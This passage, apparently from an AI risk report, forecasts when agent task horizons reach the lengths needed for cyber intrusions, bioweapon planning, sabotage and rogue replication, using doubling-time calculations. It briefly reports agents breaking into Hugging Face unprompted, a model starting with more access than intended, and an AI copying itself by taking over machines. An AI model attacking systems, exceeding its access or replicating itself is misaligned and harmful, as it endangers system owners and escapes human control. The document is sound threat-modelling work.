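For example, going from the 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6 to a working month of 160 hours is a 13.3-fold increase, or 3.7 doublings. That takes about 13 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and 26 if it doubles every seven. The next table repeats the calculation from later starting points and adds a requirement of 80% success, assuming that 80% horizons are a quarter to a sixth as long as 50% horizons, as METR originally found. The last row uses the rough estimates for real work at OpenAI, with Naam's 12 minutes as the 80% horizon.

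| Starting horizon at 50% success | Months to 50%, d = 3.6 | Months to 50%, d = 7 | Months to 80%, d = 3.6 | Months to 80%, d = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, February 2026 | 13 | 26 | 21 to 23 | 40 to 44 |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | 7 | 14 | 14 to 17 | 28 to 32 |
| 2.2 hours, real work at OpenAI, October 2026 | 22 | 43 | 35 | 68 |

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds two or more doublings, at least as many as remain between 40 hours and 160. It may add more for recent models. METR put the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. Starting from that figure, a 160-hour working month at 80% success is 26 months away at the fast pace and 50 at the slow one.

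The formula is much more sensitive to the doubling time than to the other inputs. Underestimating the length of an attack by half shifts the forecast by one doubling, or 3.6 months at the recent pace. But using a doubling time of seven months when the true one is 3.6 nearly doubles the forecast time, whatever the attack's length.

Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. Three doublings from there would give a 40-hour horizon in August 2027 at the slow pace, or in October 2026 at the fast pace. The best agents reached 40 hours between September and November 2026. This comparison is somewhat biased towards the fast pace, because METR estimated that pace from data that include these results.

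The doubling time could change. If AI speeds up AI research, as Cotra and Lifland's group expect, each doubling might take less time than the last. Going from 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 5.6 doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the increase would take 16 months. A shortage of computing power would lengthen the doubling time. Such changes matter little over two doublings but a lot over ten, so the formula is most useful for activities not much longer than those agents can already do.

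Applying the formula to the stages in the Google DeepMind survey gives dates for the two main bottlenecks. If each stage is treated as a single task done in eight-hour days, information-gathering takes about 180 hours and building the tools takes about 830. Starting from 40-hour tasks, agents would reach these lengths at 50% success in about 8 and 16 months at the fast pace. These dates are probably too late, because agents can divide much of this work among copies and an attacker can accept a success rate far below 50%. They could be too early if a stage requires a skill that agents lack, since the formula doesn't account for knowledge.

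### When other limits matter more

A common objection to using task length in threat models is that the need for long autonomous work is seldom what prevents a catastrophe. To release a dangerous pathogen, a group needs the intent, the materials, and the practical skill. People can already work on a task for months. Participants in the Active Site trial worked in the laboratory for eight weeks, but few finished the core sequence. Shevlane and colleagues' observation about well-resourced terrorist groups also supports the objection, because groups that fail despite money and determination are unlikely to lack persistence.

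The objection depends on who would otherwise do the sustained work. Suppose a plot requires materials, skill and persistence, and its chance of success is the product of the chances of having each. If a group already has a 90% chance of keeping the work going, an AI that can always do so raises the overall chance by at most a ninth. If a lone attacker has a 10% chance of keeping the work going, the same AI could raise the overall chance tenfold. Task length therefore matters most for small or unskilled groups, and for attacks that need more skilled labour than the attackers can hire.

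It matters even more when the whole activity takes place on computers. An intrusion needs no pathogen, laboratory or manual skill, and many copies of an agent can attempt it at once. The Zero Energy results show how cheap the work can become. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, while the Google experts estimated that building the tools alone for an average past attack cost more than $200,000. The comparison is unfair, since no staff defended the range and the model began with more access than AISI intended, but the difference is more than a thousandfold.

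The need for human intent is also a weaker safeguard there. Nobody asked the agents that broke into Hugging Face to attack it. Sabotage and rogue replication come from the AI's own behaviour rather than a criminal's plan, so the number of people who would want the outcome is a poor guide to the risk.

Physical limits still apply to work on computers. An AI that copied itself would need machines to run on and some way to pay for them or take them over. Defenders can also cut off access, as OpenAI did when it shut down the service the agents had used.

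For an intrusion, the forecast formula estimates when agents could do most of the work, and the main uncertainties are skill and the defenders' response. For a biological weapon, it estimates only when agents could do the planning, record-keeping and computer analysis. The rest would depend on better robots, laxer suppliers or skilled recruits, and none of these has a measured doubling time.
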